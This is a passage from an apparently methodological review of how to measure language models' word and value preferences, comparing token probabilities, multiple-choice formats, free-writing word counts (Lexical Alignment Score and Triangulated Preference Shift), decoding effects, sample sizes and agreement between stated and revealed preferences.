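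| Method | 7–8 billion parameters | 32–70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable first token | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First token, listed options only | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| First token after "My answer is" | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One option in a fixed format | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Free reply, which the model then classifies | 0.54 | 0.76 |

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) proposes supplying the opening words to fix the preamble problem, but this helped little here. Ahnert and colleagues recommend against using token probabilities to simulate surveys, because the probabilities also matched the real answers less well. But a method that predicts voters better isn't necessarily a better measure of what a model would write on its own. Free writing also doesn't fully explain the difference, since choosing one option in a fixed format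 did about as well as replying freely.

A tester who has only probabilities can sometimes remove the effect of the openers by subtraction. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that tokens such as "The" and "A" ranked high in the Gemma models' answers to both the prompts about the best thing and those about the worst. Subtracting the log probabilities for the worst from those for the best began to reveal a contrast between "love" and "despair" in the newer and larger models. An opener that is equally probable after both prompts cancels out, much as a word's general frequency does in the dialect experiments.

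### Counting words in continuations

Multiple-choice answers reveal little about wording, but a tester can let models write and count the words they use, as Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) did in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*. They took 42,000 abstracts published between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT could have influenced the writing, from PubMed, a database of medical research. They split each abstract at the sentence boundary nearest the middle, had models continue the first half, and compared the results with the human author's second half.

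The researchers used a base model and an instruction-tuned model from each of six families (Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Yi), all with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Another language model deleted preambles such as "Certainly, here is" from the continuations. The researchers then took 50 consecutive words or punctuation marks from the same relative position in each text and recorded which words appeared, treating "suggest" and "suggested" as one word. Recording only whether a word appears, not how often, keeps a few repetitive texts from dominating the results, and the fixed length keeps longer texts from having more chances to include a given word.

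Let H be the share of the human stretches that contain a word, B the share for the base model and I the share for the instruction-tuned model. The Lexical Alignment Score (LAS) is the difference between a model and the human authors:

LAS = I − H for the tuned model, or B − H for the base model

The Triangulated Preference Shift (TPS) estimates how much of the overuse arose after the base stage:

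TPS = min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

It is positive only if the tuned model uses the word more than both the human authors and the base model do, and by enough to outweigh any overuse by the base model.

Averaged over the six families, the LAS for "these" was 0.022 for the base models and 0.162 for the tuned models. The word therefore appeared in about 16 more of every 100 stretches from the tuned models than from the human authors. I − B is 0.162 − 0.022 = 0.140, so the TPS is 0.140 − 0.022 = 0.118. The researchers report 0.112, probably because they calculated it for each family before averaging.

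The TPS is stricter than the share of the overuse that arose after the base stage, because when the base model already overuses a word, the formula subtracts that overuse twice, once in I − B and again in the last term. For "these", that share was 0.140 out of 0.162, or 86 per cent.

How much of the overuse arose after the base stage varies greatly from word to word. "Furthermore" had an LAS of 0.077 and a TPS of 0.075, and "crucial" had 0.053 and 0.052, so nearly all their overuse appeared during later training. For "suggest", the tuned models' LAS was 0.093 and the base models' was 0.096, so later training didn't add to the overuse. These figures are approximate. The TPS for the "to" of infinitives (0.130) is higher than its LAS (0.123), which is impossible under the formulas if both scores come from the same abstracts. The researchers presumably excluded slightly different abstracts for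 each score, so a difference of 0.01 means little.

In five of the six families, the tuned model's overall word use was closer to the human authors' than the base model's was. When the researchers counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, the pattern reversed in four families.

This is good evidence of a learned tendency that word frequency in the pretraining text doesn't explain. The human authors continued the same abstracts, so the topic can't explain the difference. A base model and its tuned version normally share their pretraining text, so that text can't explain why only the tuned one overuses "furthermore".

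Comparing the first and last versions of a model can't show whether the lean comes from human ratings, because the tuned models went through instruction tuning as well as preference tuning. The example replies used in instruction tuning may have been full of "furthermore", though Juzek and colleagues cite earlier work that points to preference tuning. The prompts also differed, since the tuned models were told to continue the text and the base models received only the text. The results cover one kind of writing, so they don't show that the lean is stable enough to count as a general preference.

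These scores are poorly suited to testing the flinch, which is a claim about underuse. TPS mainly measures upward shifts. LAS is a difference, so, like the average differences in Marklová and colleagues' poem experiment, it hardly registers rare words. Juzek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest ratios instead. Their data would be large enough for ratios, since a word found in 0.10 per cent of the human stretches and 0.01 per cent of a model's would appear in about 42 of the 42,000 human stretches and about 4 of the model's.

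### What greedy decoding leaves out

Juzek and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. This makes the experiment repeatable, but words that are never the most probable choice don't appear in the output.

Greedy decoding can also create overuse. Suppose scientists begin a certain kind of sentence with "These" 55 per cent of the time and "Our" 45 per cent. A model with exactly those probabilities would write "These" every time, so its LAS would suggest a strong preference that its probabilities don't show. The word the base models overused most was "result", with an LAS of 0.132. Since pretraining trains a base model to match human word frequencies, greedy decoding is a likely cause of at least some of this overuse.

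Comparing two models that both use greedy decoding removes some of this distortion. But if only two words are possible and tuning raises the probability of one from 0.45 to 0.55, greedy decoding goes from never choosing that word to always choosing it. Sampling at temperature 1 would show the true change of 10 percentage points, though with more random variation.

### How many samples a rare word needs

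Estimating how often a model writes a rare word by counting takes many samples. If the model reaches the right point in every sample and gives the word a probability of 0.001 there, the word will appear ten times on average in 10,000 samples. To have a 95 per cent chance of at least ten appearances, the tester needs about 15,700 samples.

Ten appearances still give only a rough estimate, because chance would often make the count 7 or 13. Suppose a second model gives the word a probability of 0.0005. In 10,000 samples from each model, the tester can expect the word about ten times from the first and five times from the second. The standard error on that difference is about four, so it isn't enough to show that the second model uses the word less. Reading the probabilities at the blank takes one run of each model and shows that the first probability is twice the second.

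A model writing freely may also never reach a point where the word would fit. A story about a family may turn to a wedding or a house fire. If only one story in 20 reaches a moment when someone might be deported, collecting 10,000 such moments requires about 200,000 stories. Even in a large sample, counting the word can mislead if models differ in how often they write about the subject. Suppose one model writes about immigration in 1 per cent of its stories and uses "deportation" in a tenth of those, while another writes about it in 0.2 per cent and uses the word in half of them. Both use "deportation" in one story in 1,000, so the count doesn't show that the second model is five times as likely to use the word when it writes about immigration.

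Giving the model half a text to continue, as Juzek and colleagues did, keeps the topic fairly steady without dictating the words. A tester with access to the probabilities can use far fewer samples by adding up the probability of "deportation" at every point in each story, instead of counting how often the model writes it. With sampling at temperature 1, the average of these totals estimates how often the word appears per story. If the average over 500 stories is 0.004, the model should use the word about four times per 1,000 stories, even if it appeared in none of the 500. Unlike a carrier sentence, this method measures the word's probability in contexts the model wrote. But if nearly all the probability comes from a few stories about immigration, the tester still needs to sample enough of those stories.

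More samples don't help much if they are all alike. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to answer opinion questions as a described person would. On more than half the questions, the same description produced the same answer each time. The models' probabilities were also concentrated on one option, so they matched the written answers. In every model family that allowed the comparison, the tuned model gave less varied answers than its base version. For such a model, 10,000 samples may show only the most probable option, while the probabilities also show how the other options rank.

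Written answers are also sensitive to the prompt. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) describes tests that rely on them as prone to noise and heavily dependent on exact wording, so it checked its results against the probabilities of the answer options. Although free writing is closer to what users see, it is therefore not a fixed standard for judging probabilities.

### How far measures of preference agree

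Several recent studies compare ways of measuring a model's preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows a distinction from economics between stated preferences, which are the principles a model gives in answer to general questions, and revealed preferences, which are its choices in concrete situations.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in two ways for each of 24 models. They first asked the model which of two values it preferred, then used its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation between the two lists was about 0.2 when the model always had to choose. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the questions about which value it preferred. When models could also give those answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or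 below for many of them.

The rise to 0.7 probably came from removing comparisons in which the model had no clear preference. The later fall is harder to interpret because the researchers discarded neutral answers before ranking the values, and some models gave almost only neutral answers. A fill-in-the-blank test has no neutral answer, and the model gives every word a probability, even words it has no preference about. Many small shortfalls in probability may therefore be as uninformative as the removed comparisons, in which the model was forced to choose.

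A model doesn't have to act on its answer to a hypothetical dilemma, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. They also had models write about anything they liked, and used a language model to write questions that would prompt similar text. They mixed 20 of these with 180 real questions from Quora. Nearly every model chose the questions based on free writing more often than any other type. The gap between a model's most and least popular types was typically over 600 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means the model would choose the most popular type over the least popular about 97 per cent of the time.

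The models' forced choices therefore agreed with their free writing. But the models also favoured well-written questions, and a machine had written the questions based on free writing, so writing quality may explain part of the result.

In the same experiment, questions whose honest answer the user probably wouldn't welcome scored 310 points lower, other things being equal, so a model would pick one over an otherwise similar question only about 14 per cent of the time. Obscene questions scored 463 points lower. The models tended to avoid these subjects, but the scores don't show whether they soften their wording when they do answer.

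Research on social bias has compared probabilities with written output more directly, with mixed results. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) measured which gender models associated with various occupations. In one comparison, the probabilities showed more bias than the written answers for every occupation except accountant and cook. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title. It cites a 2021 study by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues that covered hundreds of models and found no reliable correlation between bias in a model's internal associations and bias in its applications. By contrast, *RPAM* (2026) says its own measure of association predicts a model's output well. The models it covers include GPT-2, GPT-Neo and a small version of T5, all several generations old.

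Agreement between measures may be improving as models become more capable. Mahajan and colleagues found that stated and revealed preferences matched better in more capable models when only the general questions allowed neutral answers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that changing how a decision is framed has much less effect on the most capable models. In weaker models, answers to different framings could sometimes reflect the same underlying belief on different numerical scales. If word choice behaves similarly, completion and free writing might rank words in the same order but give different sizes for each shortfall.

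None of these studies measured charged words both at a blank and in free writing. To compare the two, researchers could cut news reports in half, as Juzek and colleagues did with abstracts, and have the models from the April 2026 test continue them. If the words with the largest shortfalls at the blank were also the most underused in the continuations, compared with the journalists' own second halves, the flinch would predict what the models write freely.
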